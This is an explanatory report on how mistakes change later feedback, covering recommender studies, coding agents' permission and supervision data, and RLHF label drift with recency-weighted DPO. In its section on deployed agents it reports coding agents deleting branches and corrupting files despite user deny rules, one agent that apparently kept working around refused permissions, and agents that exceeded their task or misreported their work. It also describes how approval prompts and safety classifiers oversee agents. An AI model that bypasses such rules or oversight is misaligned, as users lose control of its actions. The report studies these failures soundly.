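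A change in taste alters a user's ranking of films, unlike a shift that applies to every film equally. Koren's full model describes each user by their liking for a set of hidden features, such as the amount of action in a film, and each liking also has a stable part, a trend and a day term. With 200 features, allowing for change over time lowered the error from 0.8911 to 0.8799. The model could in principle handle a user who loses interest in horror films for one evening, but it needs even more data to do so.

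Koren also tried giving old ratings less weight. Predictions improved as this discount got weaker and were best with no discount, even though people's tastes and standards changed over the years. Old ratings still helped, partly because many preferences lasted and partly because the ratings showed which films appeal to the same people. The finding may not carry over fully to AI agents. A film stays the same after its release, but a developer can replace an agent's model within months, which makes old judgements of its reliability outdated.

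Sometimes everybody's ratings shift at once. In early 2004 the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 to more than 3.6 stars. Koren found the same jump among people who had joined before 2003, so an influx of generous new customers doesn't explain it. In Koren's model, part of the rise came from a better match between people and films, which continued to improve afterwards, and part from a one-time increase in everyone's ratings. Koren suggests that Netflix may have changed the labels on its stars, so that five stars went from meaning "superb movie" to "loved it". If so, the one-time increase didn't mean that customers liked the films more.

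### How much ratings vary without an error

People disagree with their own earlier ratings even over short periods. In an experiment described in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), people rated the same film trailers several times. Only 35 percent always gave the same rating, while about half used two ratings and 15 percent used three or more.

This inconsistency limits how accurate any recommender can be, because no model can predict the random part of a rating. It also limits how quickly a system could detect a reaction to an error. Suppose a user's ratings of the same film vary with a standard deviation of half a star. One rating that is half a star lower than last time is very weak evidence of a change. If the user rates ten films again and the average is half a star lower, the drop is a little over twice its standard error and probably not due to chance.

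Some of the variation is systematic. Koren notes that people judge items relative to others they rated around the same time. A terrible film could therefore make the next one look better, much as a virtual dog that had behaved badly got higher ratings for an ordinary step. But ratings also cluster within a day, which suggests that one low rating can lead to others. We can't tell from the Netflix data which effect is stronger after a bad recommendation.

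Showing users a recommendation can also shift their ratings, as *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) found. People listened to songs from three recommender systems of differing accuracy. They saw whether the system recommended each song, rated the song from 1 to 9, and rated their trust in the system after every ten songs. Their trust reflected each system's accuracy within the first ten songs and then stayed fairly constant. A prediction that they would dislike a song lowered its rating more when they trusted the system.

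The role of trust is the less certain part of this result, because it didn't appear in the analysis that averaged over all the songs. If trust does play a role, an error could change ratings without making anyone angry or altering their taste. A listener who lost trust in the system would pay less attention to its predictions and might give a higher rating to a song it had marked as a poor match. The experiment doesn't show how trust recovers, because each system's accuracy stayed the same throughout.

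### What happens after bad recommendations

Users say that bad recommendations put them off later ones. In the surveys by Zou and colleagues, 59 percent said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time when they spent a while on an item and found it uninteresting. If this happened more often, 67 percent said they would think less of the recommendations, and 70 percent said they would eventually stop using the platform. These were yes-or-no questions about imagined situations, and many people who say they would leave a platform end up staying.

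In logs from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou, people with more signs of tolerance, such as clicking without buying, were also less active. It is unclear which caused which, because someone already losing interest in shopping will probably click on things without buying them.

People interviewed for *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) described losing trust in recommenders after poor or unreliable suggestions. One participant distrusted a platform because of advertising on other platforms. Similarly, a user might become stricter with one agent because another company's agent made a mistake, and the first agent's logs would then contain no error to explain the change.

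The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether the ads people see on its search pages change their willingness to click on later ones. Google showed two randomly chosen groups different ads for up to several months. Because bad ads get fewer clicks regardless of what people saw before, it then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from the groups' earlier experience.

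A second design tracks the change as it develops. Each day, Google shows the altered ads to a new random sample of people who normally see the standard ones, and compares this sample with people who have seen the altered ads for weeks. Both groups see the same kind of ads that day, so the difference between them reflects what the long-exposed group has learned.

The research paper *Focus on the Long-Term* reports that people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. These shifts roughly followed an exponential curve, with the same learning rate for all ten. On such a curve, if half of the shift happens in the first month, three quarters will have happened after two months and seven eighths after three. The paper attributes the shifts to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, including the pages those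 ads led to.

This is strong evidence for the first link in the chain, that bad experiences change how people respond to comparable items later, but weaker evidence for the others. People who have learned that the ads are poor have good reason to click less, so the change may not be an overcorrection. The studies also concern months of exposure to better or worse ads, while the email user reacted to one serious mistake. Hohnhold and colleagues don't report how long people took to return to their old habits once the ads were the same again. Continuing the final comparison until the groups behaved alike would measure this.

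Even large changes in quality may have modest effects on whether people come back. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment in which about two months of improvements to the recommendation algorithm raised the number of days on which people played something by 0.21 percent. The paper also cites an estimate that returning to the leading method of ten years ago would lower that number by 4 percent. Both figures are averages over all users and recommendations, so they could hide strong reactions to a few very bad recommendations.

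Pelta, Verdegay and colleagues (2020), in *Trust dynamics and user attitudes on recommendation errors*, simulated users who gain trust after good recommendations and lose it after bad ones. The outcome depended heavily on the assumed balance between gain and loss, so simulations can't replace an experiment that measures it. None of this work follows individual people after a single bad recommendation to see whether and when their feedback returns to normal, so the evidence on recovery remains indirect.

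### What recommenders gain from dislikes and skips

If negative feedback were mostly passing irritation, training on it should make recommendations worse. Google's live tests found the opposite. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, studied a platform for short content with billions of users. Its recommender reads a person's recent history and picks several hundred candidates, which a second system then ranks. Such models usually learn only to predict what people will respond to well. Wang and colleagues added a second term to the training objective:

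loss = −Σ r · log p(liked item) − Σ w · log(1 − p(disliked item))

Here p is the probability that the model recommends the item to a user with that history, and r and w are the weights on positive and negative feedback. Training reduces the loss, so it raises p for items people liked and lowers it for items they disliked or skipped.

Keeping only the first term and giving disliked items a negative weight would be simpler, but it would make training unstable because the model could lower its loss without limit by pushing p toward zero. With the new term, a dislike lowers an item's score in proportion to p, so further dislikes hardly affect an item that is already unlikely. The effect is ten times weaker at a probability of 0.01 than at 0.1.

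Wang and colleagues tested the model on real users and in 2,000 simulations. Each simulated user viewed 50 items and spent a long time on the last one, then either disliked it or didn't. The researchers compared how many of the next recommendations resembled that item.

| How the model uses dislikes | Dislike rate on the real homepage | Similar recommendations after a simulated dislike |
|---|---|---|
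| Ignores them | Baseline | No change |
| Sees them in the user's history | −0.34% (not significant) | −23% |
| Sees them and trains on them | −2.44% | −61% to −64% |

Real users were also 9.6 percent less likely to dislike the same creator repeatedly. The number of people dismissing recommendations fell by 2.05 percent, even though the model hadn't trained on dismissals, which makes it less likely that people had just given up on the dislike button. In the platform's full-screen feed, viewing that a separate model classed as unsatisfying fell by 0.35 percent, while satisfying viewing didn't change. So the system apparently removed bad recommendations without removing many good ones.

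Skips are a weaker signal than dislikes but far more common. Training on them raised a measure of overall enjoyment by 0.40 percent and the number of people who spent at least an hour a day on the platform by 0.61 percent. Post-error feedback would be most likely to show up in skips, since an annoyed viewer can skip five decent videos in a few seconds. The gains show that skips contain more useful information than distortion on average, but skips straight after a bad video may be less informative, and Wang and colleagues didn't analyse those separately.

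The simulation covers only the recommendations that follow immediately. Most people would want a 60 percent cut after a considered dislike, but a dislike made in momentary irritation would trigger the same cut. The live tests measure the average result across both kinds of dislike.

Zou and colleagues got a further gain by reinterpreting ambiguous feedback on a video platform with millions of users. They used signs that a user merely tolerated a video as a separate, weaker signal instead of treating them as interest. The share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67 percent.

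### The cost of ignoring dislikes

Many users complain that their feedback has too little effect on what recommenders show them. Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports a survey of 2,757 volunteers. Of those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3 percent felt that the controls had no effect on their recommendations, and 27.6 percent felt that they had an effect. The volunteers had installed a browser extension for reporting regrettable videos, so they were probably less satisfied than most viewers.

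Mozilla then tested the complaint in a randomised experiment, described in *Meager and inadequate*. Mozilla's browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Depending on the participant's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing. Between December 2021 and June 2022, Mozilla collected data from 22,722 people, including more than 567 million recommendations. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs of videos to see whether later recommendations were too similar to the rejected ones.

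Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of these bad recommendations that each kind of feedback prevented:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

In the control group, about 2.3 percent of recommendations were too similar to a video the person had rejected. If the same proportions held for these, a person would see 23 unwanted videos in every 1,000 recommendations without giving feedback, about 20 after a dislike and 13 after blocking the channel. YouTube replied that its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics, as 9to5Google reported. That is a fair objection to the similarity measure, but YouTube also still recommended some videos from blocked channels. These made up about 0.1 percent of recommendations, compared with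 0.4 percent in the control group.

In its experiment, Mozilla found no significant change in the controls' effectiveness between the first week and later periods, and unwanted videos became less common over time in every group. Some survey respondents still thought that the effect wore off. "Eventually it always comes back," one wrote. People may notice each unwanted video that returns without being able to see how many would have appeared otherwise.

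"Not interested", one of the weakest buttons in Mozilla's study, had a much larger effect in a later one, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024). That study used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it. Pressing the button on recommended videos removed 88 percent of the topic's videos from the homepage on average, compared with 11 percent in Mozilla's study. The automated accounts pressed it repeatedly and had no other interests, while Mozilla's volunteers kept watching as usual and may have clicked on related videos. Mozilla also counted the suggestions beside a playing video, where it found the controls slightly less effective than on the homepage. YouTube's system therefore seems to respond much more to persistent rejection than to a single press.

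Requiring persistence protects the system from passing moods, but it makes more work for the user and changes what the feedback means. If someone presses a button ten times because the first nine did nothing, they have expressed one wish, and a system that counts ten independent dislikes will overestimate its strength. The amount of feedback also depends on how easy it is to give. In Mozilla's experiment, people who had the one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 for people who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference was statistically significant only after Mozilla excluded the people who gave the most feedback, but it suggests that a more convenient button can double the number of complaints without any change in what people want.

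Better buttons can also make the reason for a rejection clearer. In December 2025, Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* reported a test that merged "Dislike" and "Not interested" for short videos. YouTube has since retired the dislike button on Shorts, explaining that a dislike could mean anything from poor sound to a matter of taste. It kept "Not interested" and "Don't recommend this channel". These separate a complaint about a video from a complaint about its maker, but neither lets viewers say whether the rejection is temporary. The buttons also help only people who know about them, and 44 percent of the 300 US adults Liu and colleagues surveyed had never heard of "Not interested".

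When a recommender overreacts to feedback, users learn to expect it and try to prevent it. Some people in Mozilla's survey skipped videos they wanted to watch because they feared that one click would fill their page with similar ones. Others logged out or opened a private window before watching. Their records make them look uninterested in things they like, and neither a day term nor a better dislike button would correct that, since the behaviour is deliberate and may last for years.

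## Deployed agents: how users change permissions and supervision

After a deployed agent makes a mistake, users can change what it may do or how closely they watch it. They can withdraw a permission, write a rule forbidding an action, read each request more carefully or switch a feature off. These reactions are more like the refusals in the email example than star ratings are, but companies hold most of the records. The public evidence consists of incident reports, surveys, company statistics and some session logs, nearly all about coding agents. It mostly concerns whether errors change later feedback and whether the change is excessive, which are the first two links in the chain.

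### Thirty incidents and what users did next

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, studied problems that users of the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) reported on GitHub. Yan first read 16 reports that looked informative. A broader search then returned 1,161 reports, which a script ranked by signs that the agent had taken a consequential action and that the user had expected control and tried to intervene. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked reports that were not among the first 16.

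To qualify, a report had to describe the user's goal, a limit the user expected to hold, and an event with real consequences. It also had to show either an apparent breach of that limit or a failed attempt to stop the agent or recover from its actions. Ordinary coding mistakes didn't count. The 28 qualifying reports described 30 incidents. This method favours well-documented cases, so the counts don't show how common such failures are. No second person checked Yan's classifications.

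A Gemini CLI user had written rules to stop the agent from deleting branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The program listed 14 deny rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. A contributor reproduced the fault and found that the program loaded the rules but didn't enforce them for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The branch survived in a remote copy.

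In another case, a Claude Code user kept safety rules in subfolders of a project, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one tool. The agent used shell commands instead, so it never loaded the rules. One of those commands wrote an invisible character into a text file. When the user noticed days later, the corrupted file had already reached the project's history and backups.

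The second incident is more typical of the collection. In 17 of the 30 incidents, the control worked as designed but the user couldn't see what it covered. Only three involved the failure of a control that the user had understood correctly. No report described anyone noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 incidents the user noticed only after damage had occurred.

In the reports that describe what users did next, most of the changes replaced trust in the agent with something the user could inspect. Users added a script that checks each file change before a helper agent makes it, or moved their rules to a place where the agent would always load them. Some switched off, or planned to switch off, a feature whose effects they couldn't predict. Others refused to press "Continue" until they could see which steps the agent would repeat.

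Most reports end with the workaround, so they can't show whether the new restrictions lasted. People usually file a report to get a problem fixed and have little reason to return a month later to say they have lifted the restrictions.

### Repairs and overcorrections

Many of these restrictions were reasonable repairs. The Gemini CLI user had forbidden branch deletion before the error, so a new check would only enforce what they already wanted. When a safeguard fails, users have good reason to add another, even if their priorities and opinion of the agent stay the same. A learning system would be wrong to treat the new check as a sign that the user cares more about branches than before, and letting the check expire once the user had calmed down would bring back the original danger.

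A much broader restriction, such as a ban on all shell commands, could also be reasonable for a while, because the user had no reliable way to block only the dangerous ones. As with the faulty address book in the email example, the ban would become an overcorrection only after the developers fixed the fault.

People can also add restrictions without becoming less willing to use an agent. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios in which an agent failed its user. Each participant judged five kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced each, and described what they would change afterwards. One participant, whose agent had made changes beyond the task, discarded those changes, redid the work by hand, added an automatic check, and started spelling out limits and reviewing every change. Yet this participant rated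 the failure only slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again.

New instructions were the most common longer-term change, at 36 percent. The changes tended to match the failure. Participants more often proposed changing permissions when an agent had exceeded its authority, and checking its work by hand when it had misreported what it did. We would expect this pattern if people were repairing a specific problem, though it doesn't show that each repair was proportionate.

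Participants who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing, on a five-point scale, to delegate again than those who found it plausible but had never experienced it. They also rated it 0.60 points less serious. People who only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards clearer instructions and more checking. A developer who asks users in advance what they would forbid after an error may therefore get stricter answers than users would give after a real one.

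The comparison can't establish that reactions fade. Mittal and colleagues recruited people who used agents often, so their sample left out anyone who had stopped using agents because of a failure. Participants may also have judged a category of failure by the mild case they had experienced.

### What makes people stricter or laxer

Users also change their permission decisions for reasons unrelated to errors. Salerno and colleagues asked about these reasons in interviews and a survey, and 107 survey respondents answered the questions about permissions.

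| Circumstance | Reported reaction | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Request to write, delete or gain higher privileges | Check more carefully | 76.6% |
| Request doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Unexpected request | Check more carefully | 63.6% |
| Work for an employer rather than a personal project | Check more carefully | 30.8% |
| Isolated or controlled environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
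| Clearly limited access | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Trust in the tool or its maker | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
| Growing familiarity with requests | Less careful over time | 33.6% |

A user may let an agent delete files in an isolated test folder on Monday and refuse to let it delete files on a company server on Tuesday without having changed their preferences. If an error happened on Monday night and the log doesn't record the environment, the refusal would look like a reaction to the error.

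People may also become stricter because of errors that affected someone else. One interviewee grew more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices more often approved actions without close review. This doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because heavy users may be more likely both to hear about incidents and to review actions less closely.

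A drop in refusals can also be misleading. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that the agent had found a way around the refusals. A log of permission decisions would show a burst of refusals followed by none, which could look as if the user had calmed down, even though the user had a new reason to worry.

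Salerno and colleagues' warning about repeated approvals applies to habit and time pressure as well as fatigue. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, said they would read nothing and just test the result. The warning matters for systems such as Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions to learn when a coding agent should ask for input.

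Among Wu and colleagues' respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A user's care with finished work is therefore a poor guide to how much thought they give to approvals.

### Approval fatigue

Users with approval fatigue stop examining requests because they get too many of them. This makes them look more permissive than they are in preference data, the opposite of the distortion from overcorrection. If the fatigue sets in before an error, it also makes their later strictness look like a bigger change than it is.

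Anthropic measured how often users refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

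The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so people protecting their own projects may do better. Even so, the result shows that approvals given before an error can be a poor baseline. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an approval rate of 86.4 percent implies that running a dangerous command has a reward about 1.8 higher than blocking it. At the 95 percent approval rate late in a session, the gap grows to 2.9. If such a user became more attentive after an error, a system that discounted the new refusals as a temporary reaction would keep this mistaken estimate.

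The form of an agent's request also affects the approval rate. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but 3 percent of its permission prompts. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, so fatigue can't explain the whole gap. A system that learned only from responses to the prompts would predict that these users accept nearly everything.

A permission that a user grants when tired or rushed can stay in force after the fatigue or deadline has passed, just as a prohibition made in anger can outlast the anger. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. When such a choice stays in force, the user sees fewer requests and so has fewer chances to reconsider.

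In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Manual prompts return only if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Newer logs will therefore contain fewer approvals and refusals, and many of those will come from sessions that were already going badly. A user's reaction to an error is now more likely to show up as an interruption, a new rule or a return to manual approval.

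### Why experienced users look both laxer and stricter

Usage data from before that change show that supervision varies with experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

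Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often, which Anthropic explains as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. If a system learned only from approvals, users would appear to become more permissive over time, whereas learning only from interruptions would make them appear stricter.

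Interruptions are also an unreliable sign of disapproval. Anthropic had its Claude model classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. Most commonly, in 32 percent of cases, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7 percent, users had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 percent they had changed their request. A system that lowered its rating of the agent's work after every interruption would be wrong in many of these cases.

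These figures compare users with different levels of experience, so they don't show what one user does after an error. The groups probably differ in other ways too. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These users may have been comfortable with automation from the start. Users who left after a serious mistake are counted only in the less experienced groups. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the product's default settings steered new users towards approving each action.

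Averages can also hide large individual reactions. Suppose experienced users normally approve everything automatically in 42 percent of sessions, but each has a serious error once every hundred sessions and returns to manual approval for the next five. Their average falls only to 40 percent. Because the errors happen at different times for different users, the curve stays smooth even though every user reacted strongly.

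### Following one person through a failure

Session logs can show how an individual responds to a mistake. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions. Developers were most likely to take over the work themselves when the agent had done more than they asked, and they did so in 13 percent of those episodes. This is probably because pressing "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse, so taking over may reflect convenience more than anger.

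*SWE-chat* (2026) classified sessions by how the user behaved and found that the most common type of user corrected the agent in detail while keeping a stable goal. This type was the most common even in sessions where people left almost all the coding to the agent, making up 37 percent of them, while under 5 percent involved a change of goal. Frequent corrections within a session are therefore poor evidence that the user's wishes have changed. Both sets of logs mainly record feedback on the error, and they don't show whether the same person was stricter in later sessions.

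*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports a laboratory study of how people handled the tasks that followed an agent's failure. The 36 participants completed six programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed its tests, and one that passed its tests despite a hidden defect. The researchers varied the order of the three between participants and recorded how often people found and fixed the hidden defect.

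| Position of the hidden defect within the round | Defects fixed |
|---|---|
| Before the visible failure | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Directly after the visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After the visible failure and one correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The drop from 50 to 9 percent suggests that people look more closely after a failure but relax after a single success. Dissanayake and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since only six people contributed to the last row (p = 0.046). If extra scrutiny merely faded, the success rate should also return to about 39 percent, not fall to 9, so the low figure may partly reflect chance or harder tasks. The first row isn't a clean baseline either, because half of its tasks came in the second round, after a visible failure in the first.

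Another result suggests a longer-lasting effect. After learning how their first three programs had done, participants fixed 51 percent of hidden defects in the second round, up from 28 percent in the first. They went beyond the required tests about as often as before (in about 92 percent of cases in the first round and 91 percent in the second), but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped, which can't be ruled out because every participant received the results.

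If users do check an agent's work more closely after a failure, their acceptances would become more reliable, and they would correctly reject more programs. Suppose one in five programs has a hidden defect and users accept every program in which they find no defect. If they catch half of the defects, about 11 percent of the programs they accept are defective. If they catch 9 percent, the share is about 19 percent. A system that gave less weight to all feedback after an error would then be discounting some of its most reliable data.

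Companies can link a user's sessions over time, but outside researchers rarely can. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summaries of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. To protect privacy, researchers never see the conversations, and every study draws its own random sample. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model, so it could compare usage before and after the release. However, it couldn't follow one user from before an error to the weeks after it.

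## RLHF data: label drift and feedback from live users

Developers train language models on pooled feedback from paid annotators, who compare pairs of answers, and from users, who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down or complain in their next message. A model's error should affect later feedback more in a continuing conversation than in an annotator's list of pairs. No published study appears to have measured that difference, but research on both kinds of data suggests why it is likely and what happens when developers train on feedback that changes over time.

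### Shuffled pairs and continuing conversations

For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of chat models, Meta asked annotators to choose the better of two outputs and collected their choices in weekly batches. An annotator loses nothing when an answer is wrong, and the next pair usually concerns an unrelated request. If a bad answer does make annotators stricter, they will judge both answers in the next pair more strictly, so their choice will rarely change.

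When a model gives a chat user a wrong answer, the user needed that answer, may have acted on it, and has to keep using the same model. Users also rate one answer at a time, so a slightly stricter standard can turn a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down.

Developers can also shuffle an annotator's pairs, which matters because one item affects the score of the next. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) analysed ratings of machine translations on a 100-point scale. The sentences came in random order, so a bad translation gave no information about the next one. Even so, translations that followed a low-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those that followed a high-scoring one.

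Averaging the scores of 15 people reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the sentences in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each person a different random order. A bad translation then lowers the score of a different neighbouring translation for each person, so the effect averages out. Shuffling can't remove the influence of something people see before they start, such as the crash video in the driving study by Dandekar and colleagues.

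Nobody can shuffle the turns of a conversation, so the feedback that follows an error follows it for every user, and pooling more users doesn't cancel the error's effect on that feedback. The direction of the effect is less certain. Mathur and colleagues found that in yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, giving one answer made people less likely to give the same answer next.

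In chat logs, users complain more often later in a conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. In the conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with GPT models, 30 of 34 second user messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 from the fifth onwards. In those from LMSYS, a site where people test models, the share rose from 43 of 74 to 24 of 25. Most of the later feedback was negative.

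This could be because users become stricter, or because satisfied users have less reason to keep writing, so the fifth message comes mostly from people whose problem remains unsolved. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare reactions to equally good answers from users who had and hadn't just seen a bad one.

### How annotators' labels drift

Annotators' labels also change for reasons unrelated to any agent's error. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana. The students' agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

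Fatigue probably contributed. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. All three worked faster over time, but they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was still high. The fall in agreement coincided with exams and deadlines, which also spread the work over more days. The students agreed almost perfectly on tweets they had all labelled within the same minute (0.98), and much less on tweets labelled more than a day apart (0.65). Abdulmumin and colleagues treat this gap in time as the best predictor of disagreement. But three people who label the same tweet within a minute may well be sitting together, and talking to each other would also raise agreement.

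A person's standard can also jump from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled uses of a rhetorical contrast in research papers, including whether they found them annoying. For recent papers, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6 percent in one batch to 10 percent in another labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch. If an agent had made a mistake between those two days, the jump would have looked like a reaction to it. The annotators also showed some ordinary inconsistency. On 80 hidden repeats, one kept the original label in 61 cases and the other in 67.

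*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for similar inconsistency in two published preference datasets. It compared scores that the same person gave to similar prompts and found that they often differed by 15 points or more. Some of these differences may be justified, since similar prompts can differ in a detail that matters.

Revising the instructions or forms can shift all annotators' labels at once. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that task structure affected how people labelled hate speech and offensive language. One explanation it offers is that people asked about both at once may pay too much attention to the difference between them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* argues more broadly that human feedback is better understood as survey results, which depend on the survey's design, than as a direct view of stable preferences. A developer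 who rewrites the safety guidelines after a public mistake may therefore get stricter labels even from annotators who never heard of the mistake. Those labels may be what the developer wants, but they reflect the new policy rather than a change in people's preferences.

These causes are hard to separate in published datasets. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference data often include timestamps and sometimes identify the rater, but usually omit what the rater had seen before, how long they had been working and when they took breaks. Checking whether raters agree doesn't reveal a shift they share.

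### Choices that people don't recognise as swapped

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choice. The method comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has replaced the option they picked. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better answer in each pair. They then had to justify some of their choices on a page that showed only the chosen answer. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

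Participants did not object in 91 percent of the 200 swaps. Some then praised the answer they had rejected. One had preferred an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, but justified the choice with a line from the other answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet.

The 95 percent interval for the undetected share is 86 to 94 percent if the 200 swaps are treated as independent. But 39 people missed all four of their swaps, while the other 11 caught 18 of 44, so the true uncertainty is larger. Participants may also have noticed some of the swaps that were counted as missed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote in the justification that the wrong answer was on display, and 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation during or after the task.

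The result suggests that many preferences between chatbot answers are too weak for people to defend or even recognise. It also casts doubt on the explanations people give afterwards. An email user asked why they refused nine requests might sincerely cite privacy when the real cause was annoyance. The result concerns labels in general, because no agent made a mistake that participants had to live with. It also doesn't show that people would choose differently if asked again, since the swap came after the choice.

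Wu then tested how mislabelling affects reward models by reversing a random share of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs. Reversing 10 percent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most quality checks to catch. But the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers shrank steadily as more labels were reversed, halving at 16 percent for a small model and 33 percent for a larger one.

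In Wu's test, it mattered more which labels were wrong than how many. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the clearest winner left most of the signal intact, while reversing them on the 30 percent with the closest contest nearly destroyed it. This bears on the fourth link, from distorted feedback to a worse agent, because a user's passing reaction to an error would probably change close calls first, such as an email the user would otherwise have barely approved. Those labels did the most damage when Wu reversed them, although Wu reversed labels in both directions and an annoyed user would push them in only one.

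### How non-stationary DPO discounts old preferences

One response to changing labels is recency weighting. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) builds it into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to three-stage RLHF.

DPO trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Let x be a prompt, a the answer the person preferred and a′ the one they rejected. The model being trained gives an answer the probability π, and the frozen starting model gives it π_ref. For each pair, DPO calculates

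h = τ · [log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − log(π(a′|x) / π_ref(a′|x))]

and minimises −log σ(h), where σ(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−h) is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The bracket measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. It plays the part of the reward gap, so a separate reward model isn't needed. The number τ sets how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point.

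Standard DPO counts every pair equally, whatever its age. Non-stationary DPO multiplies the loss for a pair from time step t by

γ^(T−t−1)

where T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. A pair from the latest step has a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, a pair loses half its weight in about 14 steps, and a pair from 50 steps back has a weight of about 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into standard DPO.

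Son and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with preferences that changed on a schedule. In one test, two existing reward models that often disagree supplied the labels. The older one labelled the early steps, and the newer one took over at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100. The researchers measured how often the trained model agreed with the newer labels at step 101. Standard DPO kept following the old preferences when most of the labels had changed and the change was recent. Across these tests of sudden change, the discounted version did better by up to 20 percentage points.

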